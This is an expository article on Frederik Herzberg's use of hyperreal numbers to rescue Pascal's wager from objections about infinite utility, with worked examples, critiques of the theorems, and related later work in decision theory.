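# Herzberg's hyperreal expected utilities and Pascal's wager

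## Pascal's wager and the trouble with an infinite payoff

Pascal's wager is an argument that a rational person ought to believe in God, or at least take steps towards belief, because believing is the best bet. The French mathematician Blaise Pascal wrote it down in the *Pensées*, the notes he left unfinished at his death in 1662. The argument depends on a reward of infinite worth, which expected utility theory, the standard modern theory of rational choice under risk, does not allow. In *Hyperreal Expected Utilities and Pascal's Wager*, the mathematician Frederik Herzberg (2011) tried to accommodate such a reward by replacing the ordinary symbol for infinity with a hyperreal number. The hyperreal numbers are an ordered number system that extends the real numbers with infinite and infinitely small numbers and keeps the usual rules of arithmetic.

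### The wager as a decision

Pascal held that reason cannot settle whether God exists, and that everyone has to bet one way or the other. Alan Hájek, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal’s Wager*, cites Ian Hacking's judgment that the wager was "the first well-understood contribution to decision theory".

A decision theorist writes the bet as a table. The columns are the ways the world might be, the rows are the available actions, and each cell holds a utility, a number for how much the person values that outcome. In Herzberg's notation, with p for the probability that God exists:

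| | God exists (probability p) | God does not exist (probability 1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| Wager for God | I | f2 |
| Wager against God | f3 | f4 |

The utility of salvation, I, is greater than every finite number, while f2, f3 and f4 are finite. Treating f3 as finite is an interpretive choice. Some interpreters put damnation in that cell and assign it a utility of minus infinity, but Pascal wrote that God's justice to the outcast is "less vast" than his mercy towards the elect, which favours a finite loss.

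The expected utility of an action is the sum of its utilities, each multiplied by the probability of the state in which it occurs. With the ordinary symbol ∞ in place of I, two rules of arithmetic apply: ∞ plus any real number is ∞, and ∞ times any positive real number is ∞. So:

- Wager for God: p × ∞ + (1 − p) × f2 = ∞
- Wager against God: p × f3 + (1 − p) × f4 = some finite number

Suppose that p, the probability that God exists, is one in a thousand, that a life without religion is worth 10 if there is no God and 0 if there is one, and that a life of mistaken devotion is worth 5. Wagering against God then has an expected utility of 0.001 × 0 + 0.999 × 10 = 9.99. Wagering for God has an infinite expected utility, which would still be infinite if p were one in a billion. Pascal first ran the argument with the even odds of a coin toss, and then saw that he needed only "a chance of gain against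 a finite number of chances of loss".

### Why the standard theorem does not apply

The calculation settles the matter only if a rational person should maximise expected utility. The usual reason for thinking so is a theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of game theory. It concerns a person's preferences among lotteries, where a lottery is any assignment of probabilities to outcomes, and it has four axioms:

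- **Completeness.** Of any two lotteries, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity.** If y is at least as good as x, and z at least as good as y, then z is at least as good as x.
- **Independence.** Mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, at the same probability, does not change which of the two the person prefers.
- **Continuity.** If y lies strictly between x and z in preference, some mixtures of x and z are worse than y and others are better.

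By the theorem, a person's preferences obey all four axioms exactly when each outcome can be assigned a real number, its utility, so that the person ranks lotteries by their expected utility. The utilities are fixed except for the choice of a zero and a unit, as on a temperature scale. Anyone whose preferences satisfy the axioms therefore already maximises expected utility.

An infinite payoff breaks Continuity. If three outcomes are worth 0, 1 and a million, a one-in-two-million chance of the best outcome, with the worst otherwise, is worth 0.5, which is less than 1. An even chance is worth 500,000, which is more, so Continuity holds. If the best outcome is instead worth ∞, a chance p of it, with 0 otherwise, is worth p × ∞ + (1 − p) × 0, which is ∞ for every p above zero and 0 at p = 0. No mixture with any chance of the best outcome is then worse than the middle outcome.

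Paul Bartha, a philosopher who has proposed his own repair of the wager, found in *Taking Stock of Infinite Value* (2007) that an infinite payoff violates Independence as well as Continuity. He took an outcome worth 0 and an outcome worth 1, and mixed each with the same chance of an infinite prize. Both mixtures have an expected utility of ∞, so the person must be indifferent between them despite preferring 1 to 0. Bartha traces all such failures to the rule that p × ∞ = ∞. In this case, though, the mixtures would still tie without that rule, as long as adding a finite amount to an infinite one made no difference.

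Edward McClennen turned the conflict into an objection in 1994. As Bartha reports it, Pascal's successors built decision theory on assumptions that rule out infinite utilities, so the wagerer cannot put an infinite utility in the table and then cite the theorem as the reason to maximise expected utility.

A defender of the wager can reply that rationality does not require Continuity. Hájek has argued this, and in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal’s Wager* he lists several other attempts at a decision theory without it. Dropping the axiom removes the ban on infinite utilities, but it does not provide a new theorem from which the rule of maximising expected utility follows. The other familiar rationale for the rule is the law of large numbers, by which a gambler's average winnings approach the expected value over many repetitions. It does not help here, because the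 strong form of the law assumes a finite expectation and nobody gets to repeat the wager. Answering McClennen's objection therefore requires a replacement theorem, and hyperreal utilities allow Herzberg to supply one.

### Tossing a coin for salvation

A different objection grants Pascal every premise and denies that the conclusion follows. Richard Jeffrey and Antony Duff raised it in the 1980s, and Hájek (2003), in *Waging War on Pascal's Wager*, developed it into the form that Herzberg answers. Pascal assumed that only wagering for God has infinite expected utility. But a person can also follow a mixed strategy, which means letting a chance event of probability q decide whether to wager for God. Take a fair coin, and the finite values used above:

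1/2 × ∞ + 1/2 × 9.99 = ∞

The coin-tosser does exactly as well as the believer. So does someone who will wager for God only if a one-in-a-million lottery ticket wins:

1/1,000,000 × ∞ + 999,999/1,000,000 × 9.99 = ∞

Hájek extends this point to every action. Even people who have a beer or worship the devil instead have some positive probability of ending up wagering for God. Every action therefore has infinite expected utility, and the theory gives no basis for choosing between them. This stronger result assumes that people never assign probability zero to their own conversion, which a stubborn atheist might dispute. The coin toss doesn't need that assumption, and it is enough to show that Pascal's argument is invalid.

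The obvious remedy is a tie-breaking rule. George Schlesinger proposed that when two acts offer different probabilities of the same prize, one should choose the act with the higher probability. Bartha remarks that it is easy to choose between a 99.9999% chance of an infinite prize and a 0.0001% chance of it. But the axioms of expected utility theory imply Schlesinger's rule only for finite prizes, so for infinite ones it has to be added as a separate assumption. Pascal did not use the rule, and Roy Sorensen called it ad hoc.

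The wager is powerful because multiplying ∞ by any positive probability gives ∞ again, so the size of p does not matter. The same property is its flaw, since it makes the size of q irrelevant too. A sound version of the argument has to give salvation a utility I that is *strictly irreflexive under multiplication*, meaning that qI is less than I for every probability q below 1, so that a 50% chance of salvation is worth less than certain salvation.

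If salvation has a finite value, a smaller chance of it is worth less. For example, if salvation is worth a million, a coin toss for it is worth about half as much. But then the better wager depends on p, the probability that God exists. If p is one in a billion and the other values are as before, wagering for God is worth about 5.001 and wagering against God about 10. With those other values, wagering against God has the higher expected utility for any finite reward if p is small enough.

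It also fits Pascal's words badly. Just before the wager, he wrote, "Unity joined to infinity adds nothing to it," and in the wager itself, he wrote, "If you gain, you gain all." Hájek takes him to mean that nothing could be better for a person than salvation. In symbols, I + x = I for every finite x, a property called *reflexivity under addition*.

This leads to Hájek's dilemma. The ordinary ∞ is reflexive under addition, as Pascal seems to want, but it is also reflexive under multiplication, so the coin toss defeats the argument. Numbers that are reflexive under neither operation make the argument valid, but then something better than salvation is always conceivable. The Pascalian would like a utility that is reflexive under addition but not under multiplication, and Hájek thought there was no prospect of finding one. In any number system with ordinary subtraction, I + 1 = I implies 1 =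 0, so a reward that cannot be improved requires a system that gives up some of the usual arithmetic. Herzberg constructs one that gives up enough to allow reflexivity under addition without also making the utility reflexive under multiplication, although he doubts that Pascal's theology calls for it.

### The hyperreal numbers

The hyperreals are on the other side of the dilemma because they keep all of the arithmetic. Abraham Robinson gave them a rigorous foundation in the 1960s, and one way to build them starts from infinite sequences of real numbers. An ordinary number such as 5 becomes the constant sequence 5, 5, 5, ..., and one adds and multiplies sequences term by term. The sequence 1, 2, 3, ... then represents an infinite number, omega (ω). It is greater than 5 because all its terms from the sixth onwards are greater than 5, and the same reasoning works for any real number.

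Some sample results:

| Expression | Sequence | Kind of number |
|---|---|---|
| ω | 1, 2, 3, ... | infinite |
| ω + 1 | 2, 3, 4, ... | infinite, greater than ω by 1 |
| ω/2 | 0.5, 1, 1.5, ... | infinite, half of ω |
| ω × ω | 1, 4, 9, ... | infinite, greater than every finite multiple of ω |
| 1/ω | 1, 1/2, 1/3, ... | infinitesimal |
| ω × 1/ω | 1, 1, 1, ... | the ordinary number 1 |

An infinitesimal is a number greater than zero but smaller than 1/n for every ordinary whole number n, or the negative of such a number. The reciprocal of ω is infinitesimal because its terms eventually fall below any 1/n and stay there.

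Some sequences are harder to compare. For example, 0, 1, 0, 1, ... is neither eventually above nor eventually below 1, 0, 1, 0, .... An ultrafilter settles such cases. It is a fixed, consistent choice of which sets of positions count as "almost all" positions. For every set, either the set or its complement counts, and no finite set counts. Two sequences represent the same hyperreal number if they agree at almost all positions, and one is smaller than another if its terms are smaller at almost all positions.

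The transfer principle makes the system usable. Under this theorem, statements of a certain logical form are true of the real numbers exactly when their translations are true of the hyperreals. If x is a positive real number and q lies strictly between 0 and 1, then qx is less than x. The same therefore holds for hyperreal x and q, including x = ω, so if salvation is worth ω, a one-half chance of it is worth less than a certainty of it. But x + 1 is also greater than x for every real number, and this transfers too, so ω + 1 is a better reward than ω. A hyperreal utility of salvation therefore meets the coin-toss objection and gives up reflexivity under addition, both because of the transfer principle.

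Transfer requires care about what the translated statement means. Every real number is smaller than some whole number, but ω is larger than every ordinary whole number. These facts do not conflict, because the translated statement is about an enlarged collection of whole numbers that includes ω.

### Herzberg's papers

Others had proposed such numbers for the wager before Herzberg. Heinz Skala had used them in utility theory in the 1970s, Jordan Howard Sobel had argued in 1996 for keeping them as an option in decision theory, and Hájek discussed them before turning to the surreal numbers, a related system due to John Conway. Herzberg added the decision-theoretic foundation that McClennen had found missing.

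Herzberg prepared a version of *Hyperreal Expected Utilities and Pascal's Wager* for LOFT 2008, a conference on the logical foundations of game and decision theory. In that version's abstract, Pascal's text is said to "demand" that salvation be reflexive under addition, while in the version published in *Logique et Analyse* in 2011, only "some interpretations" of the text demand it. Between the two versions, Herzberg (2009) published a short mathematical note, *Elementary non-Archimedean utility theory*, in *Mathematical Social Sciences*. It gives a general treatment of outcomes that are infinitely better than others, mentions military strategy and conflicts between legal norms as possible applications, and calls Pascal's wager the "prime example" from a historical point of view.

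In the 2011 paper, Herzberg restricts the wager in two ways before defending it. First, he assumes that p is not infinitesimal, meaning it exceeds 1/n for some ordinary whole number n. Without this assumption, the argument can fail even with an infinite reward. If salvation is worth ω and p is 1/ω, the chance of salvation adds only ω × 1/ω = 1 to the expected utility. With the finite values used earlier, wagering for God is then worth about 6 and wagering against God about 10.

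Herzberg also restricts the audience to people who regard Christianity as the only live alternative to atheism. This sets aside the many-gods objection, which is that other religions promise paradise too. He defends the restriction on the grounds that Pascal meant the wager for people who already had some beliefs about the supernatural but took little interest in a faith of their own, and wanted to start them searching.

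## Herzberg's two theorems on infinite utility

Herzberg proved two theorems that could answer McClennen's objection. Both keep Completeness, Transitivity and Independence. Herzberg's 2009 note limits Continuity to finite outcomes and adds a separate axiom for infinite goods. The 2011 paper keeps Continuity for every outcome but allows hyperreal mixing probabilities.

### Utilities as lists of numbers

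The 2009 theorem uses only real probabilities. Among the possible outcomes, Herzberg singles out a few special ones, x1, x2 and so on up to xn, each better than the one before. All the others are ordinary. A person's preferences must satisfy two further axioms:

- **Partial Continuity.** Continuity holds among lotteries whose prizes are all ordinary outcomes.
- **Incommensurability of Infinite Values.** Any positive chance of a special outcome, with any lesser outcome otherwise, is better than any lesser outcome for certain. (The outcomes less than x2, for example, are x1 and all the ordinary ones.)

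The second axiom is a form of fanaticism, the view that any chance, however small, of a good enough outcome is better than a guaranteed modest good.

In Herzberg's military example, a commander should risk nearly everything to win the war, and all supplies to save the troops. Victory has utility x2, saving the troops has utility x1, and supplies have ordinary utility. Suppose a plan has a 1% chance of victory, a 50% chance of saving the troops without victory, and a 49% chance of saving only supplies worth 8. Its utility is the list (0.01, 0.5, 3.92), where the last entry is 0.49 × 8. A plan that is certain to save the troops but cannot win the war has utility (0, 1, 0). The commander compares the first entries and moves to the next only if they tie. The first plan is better because 0.01 is greater than 0. Mathematicians call this ordering lexicographic because dictionaries order words the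 same way.

The proof builds the list one entry at a time. Lotteries among ordinary outcomes satisfy all the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, so the classical theorem gives them a real-valued utility, U0. Any lottery that also includes x1 gives x1 with probability p and an ordinary lottery y otherwise. Its utility is the pair (p, (1 − p) × U0(y)).

This pair ranks lotteries correctly whether or not they have the same chance of x1. If one lottery has a greater chance of x1 than another, Independence allows the person to cancel the chance that they share. This leaves an ordinary lottery on one side and some positive chance of x1 on the other, which Incommensurability ranks. If both lotteries have the same chance of x1, cancelling it leaves two ordinary lotteries, which U0 already ranks. Repeating the construction for x2, x3 and so on produces a list of n + 1 numbers.

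Herzberg states the result as an equivalence, but the direction from utilities to axioms holds only if ordinary outcomes have zero in every entry except the last. Without this condition, an ordinary outcome could be worth half of x1, and a 25% chance of x1 and nothing otherwise would not beat it. The wager depends only on the direction from axioms to utilities, which holds as stated.

Corollary 3 of the note turns each list into a single hyperreal number. The k-th infinite good is worth I to the power k, where I is any positive infinite hyperreal. The commander's first plan is then worth 0.01 × I² + 0.5 × I + 3.92, and the second is worth I. The first is greater, since 0.01 × I² exceeds I whenever I is above 100. In general, the better of two lotteries has the larger coefficient on the highest power of I where their coefficients differ, which matches comparing the lists by their first unequal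 entry.

Pascal's wager has only one infinite good, so each lottery has a utility of the form aI + e, where a is the chance of salvation and e is the contribution of the finite outcomes. For someone who uses only real-valued probabilities, this theorem already answers McClennen. But it assumes the overriding worth of salvation as an axiom. Someone who would not give up a good life for a one-in-a-billion chance of salvation violates that axiom, and the theorem gives them no reason to change their preferences.

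### Continuity with infinitesimal chances

In the 2011 theorem, Herzberg extends the lotteries to include hyperreal chances instead of using a special axiom for infinite goods. Independence must then hold for hyperreal mixing probabilities too. Infinitesimal Continuity replaces Continuity and differs only in allowing the mixing probabilities to be infinitesimal or infinitely close to 1.

Take three outcomes worth 0, 1 and ω. A chance r of the best outcome, with the worst otherwise, is worth r × ω:

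| Chance r of the best outcome | Worth of the mixture | Compared with the middle outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1/1,000,000 | ω/1,000,000, which is infinite | better |
| 2/ω | 2 | better |
| 1/ω | 1 | equal |
| 1/(2ω) | 1/2 | worse |

If probabilities must be real numbers, no mixture that includes the best outcome is worse than the middle outcome. Infinitesimal probabilities allow mixtures that are worse, and the mixture is exactly as good as the middle outcome when the best outcome has probability 1/ω.

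The two theorems therefore differ on infinitesimal chances. If the commander's list-based ranking included such chances, even a 1/ω² chance of victory would outrank every lesser good, and Infinitesimal Continuity would fail. Hájek noticed the same difference when he compared list-valued utilities with infinite numbers that have reciprocals. If "heavenly" value always takes priority over "earthly" value, even an infinitesimal probability that God exists is enough to require the wager, but if salvation is worth ω, an infinitesimal probability can make its expected value finite.

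Herzberg calls Infinitesimal Continuity "a much weaker condition" than ordinary Continuity, which is right for any three given lotteries, but it has to hold for more lotteries. Completeness and Independence are also stronger, because they cover hyperreal chances as well. For example, the wagerer must be able to rank a 1/ω chance of salvation against an ordinary good such as a nice dinner. Herzberg points out that this does not commit the wagerer to an infinitesimal probability that God exists, since one can have preferences about such lotteries without believing that one faces one.

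### The proof and what internality adds

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is a statement about all preferences on all convex sets of lotteries, meaning sets that contain every mixture of their members. It has the logical form that the transfer principle covers, so its translation is true of the hyperreals. The rest of Herzberg's proof consists of checking what each part becomes:

1. Completeness and Transitivity stay the same, since they mention lotteries but no probabilities.
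2. Continuity becomes Infinitesimal Continuity, because "some probability between 0 and 1" becomes "some hyperreal between 0 and 1".
3. Independence becomes Independence for hyperreal mixing probabilities.
4. The real-valued utility function becomes a hyperreal-valued one, and the utility of a mixture is still the weighted average of the utilities of its parts.

So an internal preference satisfies the four axioms exactly when a hyperreal expected utility represents it. The method covers only internal preferences, because transfer gives no information about sets and relations that are not internal.

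In a footnote, Herzberg says that internality is not a relevant restriction in general, because applications of hyperreal mathematics work with internal objects or their real-valued approximations. Here, however, it excludes a preference that a follower of Pascal might well have, which is to prefer every non-infinitesimal chance of salvation to a guaranteed earthly good, and that good to every infinitesimal chance. If the earthly good is worth 1, salvation I and the alternative 0, a 1/I chance of salvation is worth exactly as much as the earthly good. If 1/I is infinitesimal, so is 2/I, but a 2/I chance of salvation is worth 2, which is more than the earthly good. If 1/I is not infinitesimal, neither is 1/(2I), but that chance is worth only 1/2, so no hyperreal value of I can represent the preference.

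These preferences can nevertheless satisfy all four axioms. Suppose salvation is worth 1 and the earthly good has a value in a still larger number system, above all the hyperreal infinitesimals and below all the other positive hyperreals. Ranking lotteries by expected value in that system satisfies every axiom. But no chance of salvation exactly balances the earthly good, as one would if the preferences were internal. Every non-empty set of real numbers with an upper bound has a least upper bound, and by transfer the same is true of internal sets of hyperreals. The chances of salvation that this person ranks below the earthly good are zero and the infinitesimals. This set has upper bounds but no least one, so the preferences cannot be internal.

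Because internality is hard to interpret as a condition on a person, Herzberg replaces it with *standard-definability*, which is easier to grasp. With finitely many outcomes, a lottery is a row of numbers. A preference is standard-definable if a formula can state when one row ranks at least as high as another, using only equality, "less than", hyperreal constants and the hyperreal extensions of ordinary real functions. The formula may use "for every number" but not "for every set of numbers". For example, a preference is standard-definable if it ranks lotteries by ω times the chance of salvation minus 10 times the chance of pointless devotion. Every standard-definable preference is internal, but not the reverse, so the new condition is stronger. It still excludes the person whose preferences depend on which numbers are infinitesimal.

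The final version, which Herzberg calls the Hyperreal Expected Utility Theorem, covers lotteries with finitely many outcomes. If a person's standard-definable preference satisfies the four axioms, each outcome has a hyperreal utility, and the person ranks lotteries by expected utility. Sobel had conjectured such a result. The wager has only four outcomes, so the restriction to finitely many doesn't exclude it. Herzberg saw no clear way to prove a counterpart for the surreal numbers.

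### The wager with numbers

Suppose the probability p that God exists is 0.01. Devotion to a God who does not exist costs the wagerer 10, so f2 = −10, and wagering against God is worth 0 either way, so f3 = f4 = 0. Let salvation be worth ω. Then:

- Wager for God: 0.01 × ω + 0.99 × (−10) = 0.01ω − 9.9
- Wager against God: 0
- Toss a fair coin: half of each, or 0.005ω − 4.95

Wagering outright is better than the coin toss by 0.005ω − 4.95, which is infinite. If the reward were finite, it would have to exceed 990 for wagering to be the better choice.

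The general case takes a few lines of algebra. Outright wagering is worth

pI + (1 − p)f2

and wagering with probability q is worth

p[qI + (1 − q)f3] + (1 − p)[qf2 + (1 − q)f4].

Subtracting the second from the first and collecting the terms that contain 1 − q gives

(1 − q)[p(I − f3) + (1 − p)(f2 − f4)].

Inside the square brackets, p(I − f3) is infinite, because I is infinite and p is not infinitesimal. The other term is finite, so the sum is positive even if that term is negative, and the difference is positive for every q below 1. Herzberg's corollary covers only mixed strategies for which 1 − q is not infinitesimal, but the formula also works when it is. If q is 1 − 1/ω in the example, the difference is (1/ω)(0.01ω − 9.9), which is infinitesimally less than 0.01.

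Herzberg presents this as a new proof, on the grounds that Hájek's argument tacitly assumed that f2 is greater than f4. That criticism seems mistaken. Hájek calculates the value of a mixed strategy as a weighted average of an infinite expected utility and a finite one, so it must be less than the infinite one, even when f2 is less than f4 (for example, when f2 is −10 and f4 is 0).

### Is the size of the reward arbitrary?

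The calculation doesn't explain why salvation should be worth ω rather than 2ω or ω². Herzberg attributes to Hájek and Bartha the complaint that any such choice is arbitrary, and replies that all utility scales are arbitrary in the same way. The hyperreal theorem, like the classical one, doesn't fix the unit or the zero point.

When probabilities are real numbers, every infinite value of I gives the same ranking of lotteries. Suppose one lottery is worth aI + e and another bI + d. If a is greater than b, the first is better because (a − b)I is infinite, while e and d differ by at most a finite amount. If a equals b, the terms in I cancel and the ranking depends on the finite parts. Hájek also wrote that "it doesn't really matter" which infinite value is chosen, except when the probability of God's existence is infinitesimal.

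That exception is a problem for Herzberg's reply, because the 2011 theorem requires preferences over lotteries with infinitesimal chances:

| Lottery | Worth if I = ω | Worth if I = ω² |
|---|---|---|
| A 1/ω chance of salvation, otherwise 0 | 1 | ω |
| A finite good worth 2, for certain | 2 | 2 |

Someone who values salvation at ω takes the finite good, while someone who values it at ω² takes the chance of salvation. Because their preferences differ, their utilities cannot be the same scale in different units. Assigning numbers to two finite outcomes that differ in value fixes the zero and the unit, so the value of salvation is then no longer a free choice. In the same way, setting the freezing point of water at 0 and its boiling point at 100 determines the number for the melting point of lead.

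Rescaling is a complete answer only if the three finite outcomes of the wager are equally good. In that case, Herzberg's theorem allows salvation to have any utility above theirs. Salvation could have utility 2 and the other outcomes utility 1, so these preferences give no reason to call salvation's utility infinite.

Herzberg also replies that God determines how much each believer receives. Scripture describes the reward as infinite but does not specify its size, so some freedom in the choice of I suits the theology. This fits poorly with the first reply, because if the size of I were only a matter of units, God would have nothing to determine. And if the amount is a fact that the wagerer does not know, "salvation" is a lottery over several infinite rewards rather than a single outcome with a known utility. The uncertainty does not affect Pascal's conclusion as long as p is not infinitesimal,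 since wagering is then the better choice for every candidate for I.

Bartha raises a version of the complaint by asking why human utility should stop at ω when ω + 1 is available. Herzberg answers that it need not stop there, because the salvation of loved ones could make even a saved person better off.

### Later representation theorems

Rizza (2015), in *Nonstandard utilities for lexicographically decomposable orderings*, represents a list (r1, r2, ..., rn) by the hyperreal number r1 + εr2 + ... + εⁿ⁻¹rn, where ε is any positive infinitesimal. The first and most important entry keeps its ordinary size, and the others become infinitesimal, so they can only break ties. Rizza believed that nobody had noted this connection before, but multiplying his formula by a power of 1/ε gives the powers of I in Corollary 3. His results do go further in covering a class of orderings more general than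 finite lists, and most of them do not need the axiom of choice, the set-theoretic principle behind the usual construction of the hyperreals. However, they are about rankings in general and do not derive expected utility from preferences among lotteries.

Both of Herzberg's theorems take the probabilities in a lottery as given. Leonard Savage's theory, from the 1950s, instead derives both a person's probabilities and utilities from their preferences among actions. Molnar sought a hyperreal version of Savage's theory in *A Savage-like Axiomatization for Nonstandard Expected Utility* (2017), for people who would not bet their life against a penny at any finite odds. Savage's sixth axiom says, roughly, that one can divide the possible states of the world into finitely many parts, each so improbable that changing the outcome there would not reverse a given preference. Molnar allows countably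 many parts (as many as there are ordinary whole numbers) and argues by transfer.

The argument has a gap. Transfer turns "finitely many" into "as many as the whole numbers up to N", where N may be infinite. Molnar treats such a collection as countable, but it is uncountable when N is infinite. Every real number between 0 and 1 is infinitely close to some fraction k/N, and different real numbers correspond to different values of k, so there are at least as many values of k as real numbers in that interval. The theorem also lacks any condition like internality, without which transfer does not apply to a person's preferences.

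Russell (2020), in *Non-Archimedean Preferences Over Countable Lotteries*, extends the list-valued approach to lotteries with infinitely many possible outcomes. He assumes a generalised form of Independence and drops Continuity, without adding an axiom like Incommensurability. The resulting utilities are lexicographically ordered lists of bounded real numbers, and the lists may be infinitely long. Since all the entries are real, nobody has to choose a value for I.

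## Can salvation be unimprovable and still worth more than a gamble on it?

If salvation has an infinite hyperreal utility ω, certain salvation is better than a coin toss for it, but ω + 1 is better than ω, so salvation can be improved. Pascal seems to have thought that nothing could be added to salvation, and Hájek saw no prospect of a utility that made salvation both unimprovable and better than a gamble on it. In the 2011 paper, Herzberg constructed one by replacing the hyperreals with S, a number system that has fewer operations.

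### The system S

S contains every real number and, for each probability q above 0, one infinite value qI. Every infinite value is greater than every real number, and the infinite values increase with q. The largest is 1I, or simply I, which is the utility of salvation.

Three rules give the value of a gamble, where r is a probability strictly between 0 and 1:

- Two real numbers mix in the ordinary way.
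- A real number x mixes with an infinite value as (1 − r)x + r(qI) = (rq)I, so the finite part disappears.
- Two infinite values mix as (1 − r)(qI) + r(q′I) = ((1 − r)q + rq′)I.

A gamble with a half chance of salvation and a half chance of an outcome worth 10 is therefore worth ½I + ½ × 10 = ½I, which is less than I. Yet adding a finite amount to salvation doesn't improve it, since I + x = I for every real number x. Subtracting I from both sides of I + 1 = I would give the absurd result 1 = 0, but S doesn't define I − I, or even I + I.

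The smaller infinite values must also absorb finite amounts. If I + x = I for every real x, multiplying both sides by q gives qI + qx = qI, and qx can be any real number.

Wagering for God outright is worth pI, and a mixed strategy is worth pqI. (The paper once prints the second value as (1 − q)pI, but the proof of its Corollary 10 gives the correct coefficient.) If p is 0.001, wagering outright is worth 0.001I, letting a fair coin decide is worth 0.0005I, and wagering against God is worth some finite number. Hájek's pessimism was therefore mistaken as a claim about number systems.

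### The conflict with Independence

McClennen's objection requires more than a number system. It requires axioms that support maximising expected utility, and S conflicts with Independence, as the ordinary ∞ does. Compare two gambles that each give a half chance of salvation. One pays 0 otherwise and the other pays 1,000,000:

- ½I + ½ × 0 = ½I
- ½I + ½ × 1,000,000 = ½I

Anyone who prefers 1,000,000 to 0 must, by Independence, prefer the second gamble. In S, the two are equally good.

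Another number system would not help if it kept the distributive law, because ½I + ½x = ½(I + x) = ½I whenever I absorbs x. So someone who prefers one finite outcome to another cannot both satisfy Independence and rank gambles by expected utilities in such a system.

The conflict would also affect everyday choices. Hájek argued that every act carries some chance of ending in salvation. If having a tooth out carries the same chance with or without an anaesthetic, S gives both options the same utility.

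Herzberg avoids the conflict by assuming that the wagerer prefers salvation to the other three outcomes and is indifferent among those three, so that f2 = f3 = f4. His Theorem 9 concerns lotteries with real probabilities. If the wagerer's preferences also satisfy Completeness, Transitivity, Independence and ordinary Continuity, then a lottery with a total chance s of salvation can be assigned the utility 1 + sI, and the wagerer ranks lotteries by these utilities. Theorem 4 is the general version, for any set of outcomes with one favourite and the rest equally good.

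Theorem 9 needs correcting as printed. It represents each lottery as a point in a square whose coordinates are the probability that God exists and the probability of wagering for God. An even chance of the outcomes worth I and f4 and an even chance of those worth f2 and f3 are both the point (½, ½). The first includes a half chance of salvation and the second includes none, so the wagerer would have to prefer a lottery to itself. The paper's hyperreal corollaries about the wager use the same square. The theorem and corollaries hold if a lottery is a list of four probabilities, one for each outcome.

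### What the condition assumes and what it costs

The condition f2 = f3 = f4 combines two theological assumptions. The first is that judgement is mere separation from God, which leaves unbelievers as well off as they would be if there were no God, so f3 = f4. Herzberg identifies this with the Reformed view of hell. The second is that even if God does not exist, a life of faith is as good overall as a life without it, so f2 = f4. Peace of mind, joy and fellowship make up for the sacrifices of faith. He cites Jesus's promises in Matthew 6:33 and Mark 10:30, but a promise about what God will provide is weak evidence about a world without God.

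Only parts of Pascal's text fit the condition. "If you lose, you lose nothing" supports the second assumption. But Pascal then has an opponent reply, "I may perhaps wager too much," and answers that the stake is finite, not that it is zero. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, he also lists misery among the things to shun, and ends by promising that the wagerer will "gain in this life", which would make f2 greater than f4. Any difference among the three values, however small, brings back the conflict with Independence.

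As in the hyperreal model, the condition removes the need for an infinite utility. If salvation has utility 1 and everything else has utility 0, the expected utility of a lottery is s × 1 + (1 − s) × 0 = s, which ranks lotteries exactly as S does.

Ordinary Continuity holds too. Take three lotteries that offer salvation with chances 0.1, 0.3 and 0.8. An even mixture of the first and last offers a chance of 0.45, which is better than the middle lottery's 0.3. A mixture that gives the last a weight of 0.1 offers 0.17, which is worse. The same method works for any three unequal chances.

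Herzberg's proof of Theorem 4 takes the real-valued utility from the classical theorem, rescales it to run from 0 to 1, multiplies it by I and adds 1. Herzberg considers the Continuity assumption harmless because S has a continuum of infinite values, one for each chance of salvation. But these values correspond one for one to the real numbers between 0 and 1. A child who wants a bicycle and is indifferent among three other presents has preferences of the same form, so Theorem 4 would allow the bicycle to have the utility I.

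The wager also doesn't need infinity in this case. Wagering for God brings salvation if God exists and loses nothing if not, so it is the better choice for any p above 0, even if salvation is worth only one unit more than the alternatives. Herzberg notes that a dominance argument is enough here. S therefore answers both McClennen and Hájek only for people whose preferences never required an infinite utility.

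Appendix C of the paper contains a different system, which preserves differences between earthly goods. Each utility is a pair of a heavenly value and an earthly value, and the heavenly value takes priority. Salvation is (1, 0), and by stipulation it absorbs anything added to it. All other pairs have a heavenly value below 1. A half chance of salvation is worth (½, 0) if the other outcome has an earthly value of 0, and (½, 500,000) if the other outcome has an earthly value of 1,000,000, so the second gamble is better, as it should be. The system achieves this by giving up the distributive law. Adding an earthly 2 to salvation and then halving gives (½, 0), while halving both first and then adding gives (½, 1).

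But this system fails for mixtures of gambles. To add two pairs, one takes the larger heavenly value instead of the total. An even mixture of a 40% chance and a 60% chance of salvation should equal a 50% chance. Halving the two chances gives 0.2 and 0.3, and taking the larger gives the mixture a value of 0.3, which ranks it below both of its parts. Herzberg acknowledges the defect and recommends calculating the overall chance of salvation before assigning a utility. He has no representation theorem for this system, so it does not answer McClennen's objection.

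### Does Pascal's text require an unimprovable reward?

Herzberg prefers the plain hyperreal model to both of these systems. The plain model works for any finite values of f2, f3 and f4, and he doubts that Pascal's theology requires reflexivity under addition.

Hájek relies on Pascal's remark that unity adds nothing to infinity, and on "si vous gagnez, vous gagnez tout", which he says one could translate as "you gain everything". Herzberg points to the sentence after the remark about unity, "The finite is annihilated in the presence of the infinite". If that sentence explains the remark, Pascal was comparing sizes and meant that a finite good x is negligible beside salvation, I. This means that x/I is infinitesimal, which is true when I is ω.

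Herzberg also argues that salvation comes in degrees. In Matthew 5:19, some people will be called least in the kingdom of heaven and others great. In Matthew 11:11, the least in the kingdom is greater than John the Baptist. Herzberg finds a further hierarchy in Revelation 20:4. Pascal defended all of Scripture as inspired, even its obscure passages, so Herzberg thinks it reasonable to suppose that Pascal accepted these ranks. Herzberg admits that this is speculation, since Pascal wrote next to nothing about the afterlife.

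Ranks in heaven do not settle the dispute, though, because S allows both a hierarchy and reflexivity under addition. Herzberg writes that reflexivity "directly contradicts" a heavenly hierarchy, but a lower rank could be worth 0.8I and the highest I, and adding a finite amount would change neither. The biblical passages count against the ordinary symbol ∞, which represents only one size of infinity.

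Hájek objected that if salvation is worth ω, then ω² stands to it as ω stands to 1, so salvation is nowhere near the best thing conceivable. Chen and Rubio (2020), in *Surreal Decisions*, reply that the existence of a larger number doesn't imply that there is a better reward. Giving an apple the utility 1 and salvation ω represents the same preferences as giving them ω and ω². Something is better than salvation only if the person prefers some actual prospect to it. They also doubt that it is rational to be indifferent between salvation with an apple and salvation without one.

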